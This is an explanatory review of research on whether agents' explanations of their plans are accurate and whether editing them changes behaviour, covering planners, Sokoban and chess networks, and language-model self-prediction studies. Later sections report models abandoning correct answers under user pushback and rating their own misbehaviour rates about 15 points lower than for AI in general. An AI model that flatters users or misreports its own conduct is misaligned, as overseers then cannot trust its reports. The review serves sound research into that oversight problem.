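# Agents That Explain Their Own Plans, and Whether Editing the Explanation Changes the Plan

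## What it means to explain a plan and to edit the explanation

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and then responds to the results. Examples include chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that book flights through a web browser. Many of today's agents learn their behaviour from examples or by trial and error, so the rules they follow aren't written down for people to check. One remedy is to have the agent explain, in words or another readable form, what it is about to do and why. An accurate explanation lets people catch a bad plan before the agent carries it out. If people could also edit the explanation and the behaviour changed to match, they could correct an agent without retraining it. Accuracy and responsiveness to edits are separate properties, and an agent can have either one without the other.

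Suppose a delivery robot has to bring a parcel from the post room to an office one floor up, either by a long corridor with a ramp or by the lift. Its screen shows "I will take the corridor because the lift is slow." Someone replaces this with "Take the lift." Whether the robot then takes the lift depends on how its software uses the text on the screen, which a reader can't tell from the explanation itself.

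### Policies, plans and reports

The robot's policy is the rule that turns what the robot has observed into its next action. In a learned agent, the policy is usually a neural network, which takes in camera images and other readings as numbers, transforms them through layers of arithmetic, and outputs a motor command. Training adjusts the arithmetic until the commands tend to lead to deliveries.

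*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a plan as a list of actions that takes the agent from its present state to its goal, and a policy as a mapping from any state to the action to take there. A robot can deliver a parcel by following a policy, without any such list. Suppose its network has learned to turn left at the post-room door and to keep rolling while there are walls on both sides. The robot will arrive by the corridor, even though, when it was at the door, nothing inside it related to the ramp at the far end.

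A network that plans may store its plan as a pattern of numbers rather than a list of steps, so learned agents need a looser definition. A workable definition of a plan is information, inside or beside the agent, about its future actions that helps bring those actions about. A receptionist who has watched the robot for a month may be able to predict its route as well as anyone, but her prediction is not a plan because it doesn't help cause the robot's movements.

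"I will take the corridor" is a self-prediction, the agent's own statement of what it will do. Adding "because the lift is slow" makes it a self-explanation, which has two claims to check. The robot may take the corridor as predicted but give a false reason. If it would still take the corridor when the lift was fast, the lift's slowness isn't its reason. An edit can change either the action or the reason. The person in the hurry changed the action. She could instead have changed the reason to "the lift is fast today" and seen whether the robot chose a different route.

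Robots that can explain their plans, but can't revise them when someone edits the explanation, have existed for a decade. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) describes a mobile robot that carries objects to offices and can narrate its route in plain English. A planner computes the route as a series of points on a map. Another program then labels the points with corridor names and room numbers, divides the route into segments and fills in a template sentence for each. One narration describes a trip from office 3201 through a corridor, up the elevator to the seventh floor, over a bridge and past a kitchen to office 7416. The narration is unlikely to misstate the route, because it is generated from the route the robot follows. But the planner doesn't take the narration as input, so changing "elevator" to "stairs" in the finished text would not change the route.

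### Four ways the edit can fail

Suppose the person types "Take the lift" and the robot doesn't take it. The robot may have had no plan. It may simply react at each junction, while a language component that has learned what such robots usually print produces the sentence about the corridor. That sentence may be accurate every time because the robot's habits are regular, but there is still no plan for an edit to change.

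Alternatively, there was a plan, but the report of it was wrong. The network may already have selected the lift when the report gave a different route. A less obvious error is to report the right route but invent the reason. For example, the robot may avoid the lift because its wheels used to catch on the metal sill during training, and the lift's speed had no effect on the choice. A fluent but false claim is usually called a confabulation. A person who responds to it by arranging for a faster lift, or by typing that the lift is now fast, is addressing a reason that played no part in the choice.

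The narrating robot has a plan and reports it accurately, but no part of the system reads the edited report. Connecting the screen to the network does not guarantee that an edit will change the plan, because the network may learn during training to ignore an input that only repeats information it already has.

The remaining failure is easy to miss because the robot does take the lift. It might also drive faster than before, because curt instructions accompanied urgent parcels in its training data. Or it might have reacted only to the word "lift", in which case "Do not take the lift" would have sent it there too. Some extra changes are appropriate. If the robot was supposed to drop off a second parcel in the corridor, taking the lift means that this parcel must wait. The problem is changes that do not follow from the new text, and checking only the robot's route will not reveal them.

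If the robot still goes down the corridor after the edit, an observer cannot tell whether the explanation was inaccurate or the network does not use the text. These faults need very different repairs. Making the explanation more accurate will not make edits work if the network does not use the text. Making the network follow the text may make the robot easier to command, but it will not help anyone understand the network if the explanation was inaccurate to begin with.

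### Two kinds of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it fits what actually drives the behaviour, but the word has no standard definition. The most useful split for present purposes comes from Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, who trained agents to act on their own messages. Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which behaviour is consistent with what the agent reports when nobody interferes. Causal faithfulness is the degree to which behaviour becomes consistent with a new report after someone has replaced the old one. In symbols, with z for the reported route and z′ for the one a person puts in its place:

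- correlational faithfulness = P(the robot takes z, given that it reported z)
- causal faithfulness = P(the robot takes z′, given that someone changed the report from z to z′)

The delivery robot can score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. Suppose it makes a hundred deliveries, 70 by the corridor and 30 by the lift, and the screen shows the right route each time. It then repeats the same deliveries, but before it sets off on each one, a person replaces the sentence on the screen with one that names the other route. If the text is only an output, the robot takes the same routes as before and never follows the edited text. The text matched the route in the first hundred runs because one internal state controls both the wheels and the screen, but the screen has no influence on the wheels.

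Roy and colleagues make the same point about decoders, small networks trained to turn an agent's internal state into something readable. A decoder shows that information is present in the agent, but not that the agent uses it. Causal faithfulness is structurally impossible for a decoder whose output does not feed back into the agent, however accurate the decoder is.

A causal score has to be compared with the rate that random text would reach. If the person had chosen her replacement sentences by tossing a coin, about half would have named the route the robot was going to take anyway, so the score would have been near 50% even if the sentences had no influence. The score also doesn't capture side effects, because it measures only whether the robot took the lift.

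Roy and colleagues call causal faithfulness the much stronger property, which is fair for an agent that reads its own text at every step but not for every design. A robot's software could send a sentence to the controller only if a person has edited it. Every edit would then work, but the unedited sentences could be wrong half the time. So a person who has seen an edit succeed still has no evidence that the original explanation was true.

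### Planners whose plan is a list

Most of these difficulties are new. Older systems, called classical planners, work from an explicit model that a person has written. For each action, the model lists the conditions that must hold beforehand, the effects, and a quantity to minimise, such as time. A search program then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, preferably the one with the lowest total. In the delivery case, the model might give the corridor 150 seconds and the lift 240, and the planner would return a short list of steps that uses the corridor. That list is the plan and can also serve as the report. The robot executes whatever the list contains, so a person can change the plan by replacing the corridor steps with lift steps. Software can then check that the new steps are possible and add up the time.

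NASA staff edited plans in this way when they drew up each day's activities for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes software in which an operator drags an activity to another time and the system moves other activities as needed to satisfy every constraint. Here too an edit changes more than the person touched, but the changes follow from written rules and appear on the screen. The software also had a button that planned the whole day automatically. Its plans included nearly as many observations as possible, but operators rarely used it. They could see every step of these plans, but the plans had no intuitive structure, so the operators could not explain them at the meeting that had to approve them. The plans also neglected preferences that nobody had managed to encode.

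Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, listed six questions that a planner should be able to answer, including why it chose an action, why it did not choose the one the person would have chosen, and why it must (or need not) replan now. They answer the "why not" question by trying the alternative. In their example, two rovers collect samples and images in a plan that lasts 53 time units, and a user asks why Rover0 took a certain rock sample instead of Rover1. They removed Rover0's sampling action from the model and ran the planner again. The new plan took 63 units, which partly answered the question by showing that the user's idea made the plan longer. It also left Rover0 with nothing to do, which prompted a further question. The explanation was that Rover0 could not reach the soil site and did not carry the right camera, so the rock sample was the only job it could do.

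Fox and colleagues also noticed that a planner can include a user's edit in the plan and still undo its effect. If a user forces "enter the lift" into the delivery robot's plan, the optimal continuation may be to leave the lift at once and take the corridor. Forbidding a return to the same state only postpones the problem, since the new plan can rejoin the old one a few steps later. At that point, the useful explanation compares the two plans on the measure the planner minimizes.

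In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argued that a plan usually looks odd to a person because they have a different model of the task. The robot's plan has the lowest cost in its own model, but another plan seems to have a lower cost in the person's model. In model reconciliation, an explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model, and it is complete once the robot's plan also has the lowest cost in the corrected model.

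Their example is a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. A person who does not know this sees a pointless extra step. The person's model and the robot's differ in three places, but learning that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make sense of the plan. For the delivery robot, the person may think that the lift takes 60 seconds. Once she is told that it takes 240, she sees that the corridor, at 150, is the better choice. This changes her model but not the robot's plan. Chakraborti and colleagues write that in reconciliation the planner "does not change its own behavior". They also allow only corrections that agree with the planner's model, which may be wrong about the building. If an engineer repaired the lift yesterday and nobody updated the robot, a complete explanation will replace the person's true belief with a false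 one.

The 2017 paper mentions in passing that further dialogue could update the robot's model instead, and later work has taken this up. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account in which the user may correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) implements a version for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. If the robot reports that it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can object that it is closed, and the system overwrites that entry in the robot's model. This works for facts about the current scene, but teaching the robot a new kind of object or a new skill still tends to need an expert. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system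 in which a person questions a plan in ordinary language and changes the goals it must meet. Language models handle the translation, and a separate planner computes the new plan.

All these corrections change a model, a goal or a list that the planner is built to read. A learned policy has no such component unless its designers or its training have created one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) assumes that users may be unable to alter or retrain the policy, and shows them how the surroundings would have had to differ for the agent to act as they wished. The person by the delivery robot would learn that it would have acted as they wished if the lift door had been open, and could press the button to open it.

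For a learned agent, then, the first question is whether it has an internal plan at all. The next are how well it can report that plan and whether the report is a forecast or an intention. Later sections cover ways of making edits to an agent's report change its behaviour, first through training and through translating internal activity into text and back, then in robots, language models and working software agents. The final sections cover how training changes the value of explanations, and then the evidence as a whole.

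## Finding a plan inside a trained agent

An agent can reach its goal without a plan, so behaviour that looks planned is weak evidence of one. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) sorts agents into three types by how they choose an action. All the agents learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

An explicit planning agent tries out actions in a world model, a learned simulator of its surroundings, before it acts. MuZero, for example, does this with a hand-written procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The search runs many imagined continuations, with more of them on branches that look promising, and MuZero then takes whichever first action the search tried most often. Thinker also has a world model, but it learns which imagined actions to try and how to use the results.

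An implicit planning agent behaves as if it were planning, although it has no world model or search procedure. The standard example is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that has a memory and runs several rounds of computation before each move. It solves more puzzles when given extra rounds, as one would expect if it used them to look further ahead.

A non-planning agent only reacts. Chung and colleagues give the example of IMPALA, a common training method, which they paired with an ordinary image-processing network. They call the resulting agent non-planning because it has no search procedure and such agents tend to do badly on problems that need foresight. Nobody had looked inside the network to confirm that the agent doesn't plan.

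### Predicting the next five moves

Chung and colleagues trained all four agents for 25 million moves on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The character can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

They then trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast each agent's next five actions. A forecast counted as correct only if all five were right. The researchers also painted a random empty square blue, which changed nothing in the game, and had the predictor give the probability that the agent would stand on it within five moves.

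In every test, the predictor received the current board and the action the agent had just chosen. The inner-state approach also gave it part of the agent's computation. For MuZero, this was the imagined continuation that the search had visited most, and for Thinker it was all the imagined continuations. For DRC, it was the network's memory after each round, and for IMPALA it was the output of the last image-processing layer. With 50,000 moves of training data, accuracy in predicting MuZero's actions rose from 40% without the plan to 87% with it. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The predictors for DRC and IMPALA improved only moderately.

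Explicit plans did best because an imagined continuation is already a sequence of future actions, so the predictor hardly has to decode it, and because these agents tend to do what they imagined. But MuZero searches again before every move and may choose a different action from the one it planned. Rewriting the fourth step of a saved continuation would therefore not necessarily change the fourth move.

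The moderate gains for DRC and IMPALA are harder to interpret. The activations, which are the numbers a network computes at each layer, might contain a plan, or they might just describe the current board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw picture. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the supposedly reactive agent gained too. Chung and colleagues left open which explanation is correct.

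Activations from DRC and IMPALA did not help the predictor with the blue square. The square had no effect on reward, so training gave these networks little pressure to represent it. Adding IMPALA's earlier layers improved the event forecasts slightly, probably because those layers still encoded the blue. MuZero and Thinker had an advantage because the researchers had trained their world models to reproduce the whole board, including details that did not affect reward. Similarly, a delivery robot's plan could give its exact route without showing whether it will roll over a wet patch of floor, if its network does not represent wet patches.

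The second approach was simulation. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA and let each agent play five moves inside it, though neither agent used the model to choose its moves in the real game. The predictor then received a record of the simulated moves. When the world model was accurate, these records gave better forecasts of both actions and events than MuZero's and Thinker's plans did. But this success isn't evidence that an agent plans, because a purely reactive agent would also act the same way in a good simulator as in the real game.

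The researchers also made the world model worse by shrinking it, by randomly replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with standing still, or by displaying the character up to one square from its true position. Forecasts of actions generally lost less accuracy when based on explicit plans than when based on simulation. Chung and colleagues suggest that a search can work with inaccurate predictions of the future as long as its reward estimates are good. An agent in a faulty simulator, by contrast, meets boards unlike any it saw in training and may behave differently.

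Neither approach was consistently better for events. Knowing the next five actions helps little if the model no longer tracks the object involved in the event. In an example from the shrunken model, the blue square vanished from the predicted boards and a box passed through a wall. These tests used only one game and one trained agent of each kind in each setting, so I wouldn't put much weight on small differences between agents.

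### Reading a plan from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) later studied whether DRC's memory holds a plan. "Model-free" means that the agent has no built-in world model, so a definition of planning that requires one would rule it out from the start. Bush and colleagues instead required that the agent form plans, that it evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does.

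Their DRC agent played on an 8×8 board. It had three layers, which each ran three times per move and held 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the plan might take the form of a map. For each square, they looked for two pieces of information:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever will
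- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever will

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after a game had ended.

To look for this map they used probes, small models trained to read one piece of information from another model's activations. For a single square, the probe takes the 32 stored numbers, written g, and computes a score for each possible value k as a weighted sum:

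score(k) = w_k · g

The probe's answer is the value with the highest score. Such a probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, far too few to solve Sokoban by itself. It could still exploit regularities in the board, such as boxes rarely moving away from targets, so the researchers trained baseline probes on the board alone.

Most squares on most boards have the value "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five values. The F1 score for a value is high only if the probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Probes on the best layer scored about 0.93 for box pushes, against 0.25 for the baseline, and about 0.85 for the agent's own steps, against about 0.23.

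Adding the neighbouring squares to the probes' input raised the baseline for box pushes to about 0.52 but barely changed the score from the activations, so the network seems to store information about each square at the matching position in its memory.

The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its future actions as a sequence. They trained much larger probes on an entire layer to predict the action one to ten moves ahead. These did only a little better than equivalent probes trained on the raw board. So this agent's plan looks like arrows drawn on a floor plan, with nothing to show when each move happens. A sentence such as "first I'll push the left box, then the right one" would need information about order that the arrows alone don't supply.

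The arrows also change while the agent computes. Bush and colleagues decoded the map after successive rounds and saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one level, the first map showed a short route for a box down a corridor to a nearby target, but the box would have blocked the agent's way to the rest of the puzzle. Over the next few rounds, the arrows moved to a longer route that left the corridor open. When the researchers put a new wall across a planned route mid-game, the map changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the map changed in some levels and stayed the same in others.

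Those examples were selected, and they come from levels designed to make the plans easy to see. The numerical evidence comes from making the agent stand still for the first five moves of a game, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the decoded map predicted what the agent later did more and more accurately.

The researchers also built levels with a trap. A box sits beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target seals off another box and target at the far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three waiting moves to do so when it was 14 squares long. A search that moves back along the corridor a little in each round would produce this pattern.

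### Writing a different plan into the activations

A probe is a kind of decoder, so its success shows only that the information is present in the activations. Suppose the delivery robot takes urgent parcels by the lift, and urgent parcels have red labels. Its network registers the label through the camera, so a probe could use those activations to predict that the robot will take the lift. But if the robot chooses its route from an urgency code in the delivery order, changing the network's representation of the label would not change the route. The probe would be accurate even though the label information it uses plays no part in the robot's choice.

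To find out whether the agent uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues turned the probes around. The weights w_k that detect the value k also give a direction in which to change the activations, so they added them to the memory of the chosen square:

new g = g + w_k

This is bound to raise the probe's score for k, but it changes the agent's behaviour only if the rest of the network responds to the same pattern.

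The researchers tried this in levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In some levels the routes were for the agent, and in others they were for a box. The researchers wrote "never" onto the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction onto the first square of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, they added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

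| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random control | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors used as controls worked more often than one might expect, and their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across sets. Presumably some random disturbances along the short route are enough to steer the agent away from it. The result is weakest for boxes in the first layer and clearest for boxes in the third, where random vectors almost never worked.

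In further tests, fewer attempts worked when the researchers left out the "never" marks on the short route, and the drop was much larger for the agent's path than for the box's route. Success also depended on the strength of the added vector, which had little effect when scaled down too far and disrupted the agent when scaled up too far.

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, they wrote only the first arrow of the long route, but the map decoded after the change contains the long route. So the network had computed the remaining steps to fit the new beginning, which is what a person editing a plan would want.

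There is also evidence that an edit can improve the agent's play. The researchers took 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. They wrote in a single arrow, either for the agent to enter the corridor or for the box to move out of the way. With the right layer and strength, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed. General disruption doesn't easily explain this, since the agent still had to finish the puzzle. The effect depended heavily on the layer. In the second layer, the arrow for the agent's step worked very well, but the arrow for the box did no better than a random vector.

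In both studies, the researchers read the plan from the agent's activations, without any explanation from the agent. DRC outputs moves and an estimate of future reward. The researchers produced the arrows by choosing what to look for and training probes on recorded games. The macro F1 score resembles a measure of correlational faithfulness. The interventions come close to a test of causal faithfulness, but the researchers changed the activations directly instead of editing a readable report.

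### Follow-up work on Sokoban

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined another DRC agent and found that the probes were more elaborate than necessary. Each layer stores 32 numbers for each square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by eye. They named 59 of them path channels because high values marked squares from which a box or the agent would later move, usually in one particular direction.

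They then erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Since there are more path channels, they repeated the test with a random 37 of them, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

Changing the channels directly also redirected the agent more reliably than using probes. Over 10,000 moves, changes to the box channels produced the intended alternative action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That seems too strong for boxes, where the probe did almost as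 well as the channels, though the gap is large for the agent's own movement.

The highest score, 99.7%, came from channels that hold only the next action. Editing these channels almost always changes the next move, but they contain no later steps, so a high success rate doesn't show that an edit changed a plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network builds its routes. Some of its weights extend a route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level. They found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

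Training penalised every step, and the agent usually prefers shorter routes, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The agent tends to choose a short route because its two ends join up sooner. The researchers used this to get the agent to take the longer of two routes. If such an agent could talk and said "I chose this route because it is shorter", the statement would fit nearly all its choices but would misdescribe how it made them.

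It is less clear how far these findings extend beyond DRC and Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Looking ahead in chess

The best evidence from another game comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. Researchers have studied the network with the search switched off, when it must pick a move in a single pass. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported that the network represents the move the player will make after the present one, and uses it to choose the present move. The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models. Language models can also look ahead, for instance by settling on a rhyme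 before writing the line that leads to it.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to longer sequences, mainly using activation patching. Cruz ran the network on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered board with a different best move, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. If this made the network much less likely to play the right move, the network had been using information stored at that square. Cruz found effects from the squares of the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh, counting both players' moves.

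The effects depended heavily on which moves in a puzzle ended on the same square. The fifth move's square mattered a great deal in some puzzles and hardly at all in others. The network also seemed to represent more than one line of play. When there were two good lines and Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one, the network often switched to the other.

Probes could decode the squares of the opponent's replies, but there was no clear evidence that the network uses this information. When a reply landed on a square that no other move shared, patching that square had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. Cruz allows that the network may use the information in some indirect way that patching misses.

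Information about future moves can also influence the network without determining its final choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final move-choosing stage to its earlier layers to see what it would play if the computation stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but ended up below another move in the final output. Using the same selection criteria, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

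The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Probes could decode the future moves, and disrupting the network's representation of those moves still made the right move less likely. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. A second output of the network, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the right move more highly in 97.0% of cases.

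Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in the forgotten puzzles. When they altered the activations to counteract that preference, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles. In every one of them, an explanation that accurately reported the line the network had worked out would have failed to predict the move it originally played. To predict that move, the explanation would also have had to include the preference for safety.

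## What a language model can report about its own behaviour

The Sokoban and chess networks output only moves and scores, so researchers had to read any plan from the activations. A language model outputs text, so anyone can ask it to predict what it would do in a given situation. To check the prediction, an experimenter puts the model in that situation, in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the prediction, and compares what the model does with what it predicted. The experimenter doesn't alter the prediction, so the test measures only correlational faithfulness.

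### Predicting one short answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own output. For example, a model might be given a short text to continue in one conversation, and be asked in another for the third letter of the continuation it would write. They fine-tuned models on such questions, training them further on a smaller set of examples, with each model's actual behaviour as the correct answers.

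After such training, a model could score well just by learning its own habits from the examples, as an outsider would, so a good score doesn't show that it knows anything special about itself. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts itself better, it must be using something that the records don't contain. This advantage is called privileged access, meaning that a model can describe itself better than another model could with the same data and resources. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, after training on Llama's behaviour.

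In a further test, the researchers took a model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it to behave differently, without including any self-prediction questions in the new training. Its predictions then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about its behaviour would have kept describing the old behaviour. The predictions therefore depended to some extent on whatever was now producing the behaviour, though most were still wrong.

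The method failed on long outputs and gave no self-advantage on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. Both failures matter for explanations of plans, because a plan covers a long stretch of behaviour and an honest explanation should include the influence of pressure from a user.

### Self-knowledge or resemblance

A model could pass this test without examining itself. A sceptical commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum post about the research, suggested that the fine-tuned models had learned to ignore the hypothetical framing, treating "what would the third letter of your response be?" as "what is the third letter of the answer?" and then doing the task as usual. One of the researchers replied that consistent success on questions where models behave differently would still suggest a minimal kind of introspection. The disagreement is partly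 about what "introspection" means, but it also matters in practice, because a model that predicts its action by running through the task again may get the action right without having any information about why it chose it.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised a different objection. Two models trained on different data will differ in many ways, so one may predict itself better than it predicts the other without any introspection. The researchers tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where the probability a model gives to a sentence directly measures what it has learned. A model might give "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here". They then asked the models about such sentences in words, and checked whether each model's answers matched its own probabilities better than a near-identical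 model's answers did. They found no evidence of this.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts parts of both results. On his reading, a language model has a better model of itself than of others because it has access to its own learned abstractions. But he doesn't think the experiments show that a language model is aware of how it processes anything.

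Results from 2026 still conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about how their answers would change if the input changed. This substantially improved their predictions, including on prompts from a source not used in training. But after training on claims about the other model, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

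*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite from a different test. A model explained itself, and a separate predictor used the explanation to forecast the model's behaviour. The model's own explanations helped the predictor more than explanations from other models did, even when the other models were stronger. Part of the advantage may come from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which the outside explainers couldn't see. But the Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning and had the advantage too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Song and colleagues' objection also applies here, because the outside explainers came from different model families, and a closely related model might have explained the behaviour just as well.

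### Predicting behaviour across many situations and steps

Before deploying an agent, people want to know how often it will give in to pressure, misuse a tool or break a rule. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested such predictions on nine behavioural evaluations. They used six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), and ran the frontier models with and without reasoning.

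Each evaluation measures a rate under several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The model predicts the rate for every subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the predictions don't indicate in which subjects the model abandons correct answers more often.

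Blandfort and Pawar then asked each model about itself and, in otherwise the same words, about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well the other models' answers about themselves predicted each model's behaviour. The average correlations were as follows.

| What the models saw | Model's answers about itself | Model's answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
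|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Models did better with more information, but asking a model about itself gave no advantage. A model shown its own measured record on other conditions reached a correlation of 0.19, while an outside model given the same record reached 0.28. Frontier models did not do detectably better than smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

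The wording had one effect, which was that models described themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. Where a high rate reflects well on the model, they gave themselves higher rates. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the rest, but it is still a reason not to be reassured when a model says "I would not do that".

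A possible excuse for the models is that there was little to know about them individually. If all models find the same subjects hard, an answer about AI in general is also an accurate answer about each of them. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. The share was about 0.04 for exam performance, where there was almost nothing individual to report. It was about 0.97 for an evaluation built on τ²-bench, in which an agent has to follow a policy while dealing with a customer over many steps.

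That evaluation comes close to asking an agent to predict its own actions over many steps, and it left the most room for self-knowledge. Models that saw the opening of each scenario predicted their own rates with a correlation of 0.11. Answers to the question about AI agents in general did worse, at −0.09, while other models' answers about themselves did better, at 0.24. On a second evaluation from the same source, the correlations were 0.22, 0.02 and 0.21, in the same order. The first-person question therefore predicted better than the general one, but model-specific knowledge isn't needed to explain this, because other models' answers were at least about as useful.

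These numbers reflect both a model's self-knowledge and the difficulty of forecasting a long exchange from its first moments, as Blandfort and Pawar point out. The agent's behaviour depends partly on what the customer says later. Some of the frontier models also misbehaved so rarely that there was no variation to predict. And a rate for a scenario contains much less information than a plan. A model could correctly predict that it breaks the policy in a fifth of cases without being able to list its next five actions in order.

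Blandfort and Pawar suggest that their results look so much worse than Binder and colleagues' because the two studies asked models to report different kinds of information. The network computes the third letter of a reply, or something close to it, in the same pass that produces the reply, so training can connect that information to a report. A rate across many situations, however, is only a pattern in the network's behaviour that no single pass computes, so training can at best teach it to the model like any other fact. Blandfort and Pawar haven't tested this explanation, but it fits both sets of results.

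### What would count as introspection

If models can't describe themselves accurately when asked, developers might train them to do so. Belinda Li calls this programme introspective interpretability. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained networks, usually with specialist tools. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2026) proposes that the model itself should answer questions about its workings. Li's definition of an introspective model has three parts, which she illustrates with a model that gives medical diagnoses.

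Self-consistency means that a model's descriptions of its own behaviour or internal mechanisms are accurate. For example, if a self-consistent model diagnoses acid reflux because the patient suggested it, the model will report that the suggestion influenced the diagnosis.

Causality has to run in both directions between a model's behaviour and its description of itself. If developers train the model to be less sycophantic, its description should change to match. If they train it to state that it ignores patients' suggestions, it should begin to ignore them. Binder and colleagues' test with the changed behaviour looked at whether behaviour affects description. The requirement that description affect behaviour is close to causal faithfulness, but Li's version also covers changes that people make through prompts, training or interventions on activations. Li concedes that this may be impossible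 to enforce for every kind of change. Sam Marks, who commented on her drafts, pointed out that training might break the mechanism that produces the descriptions.

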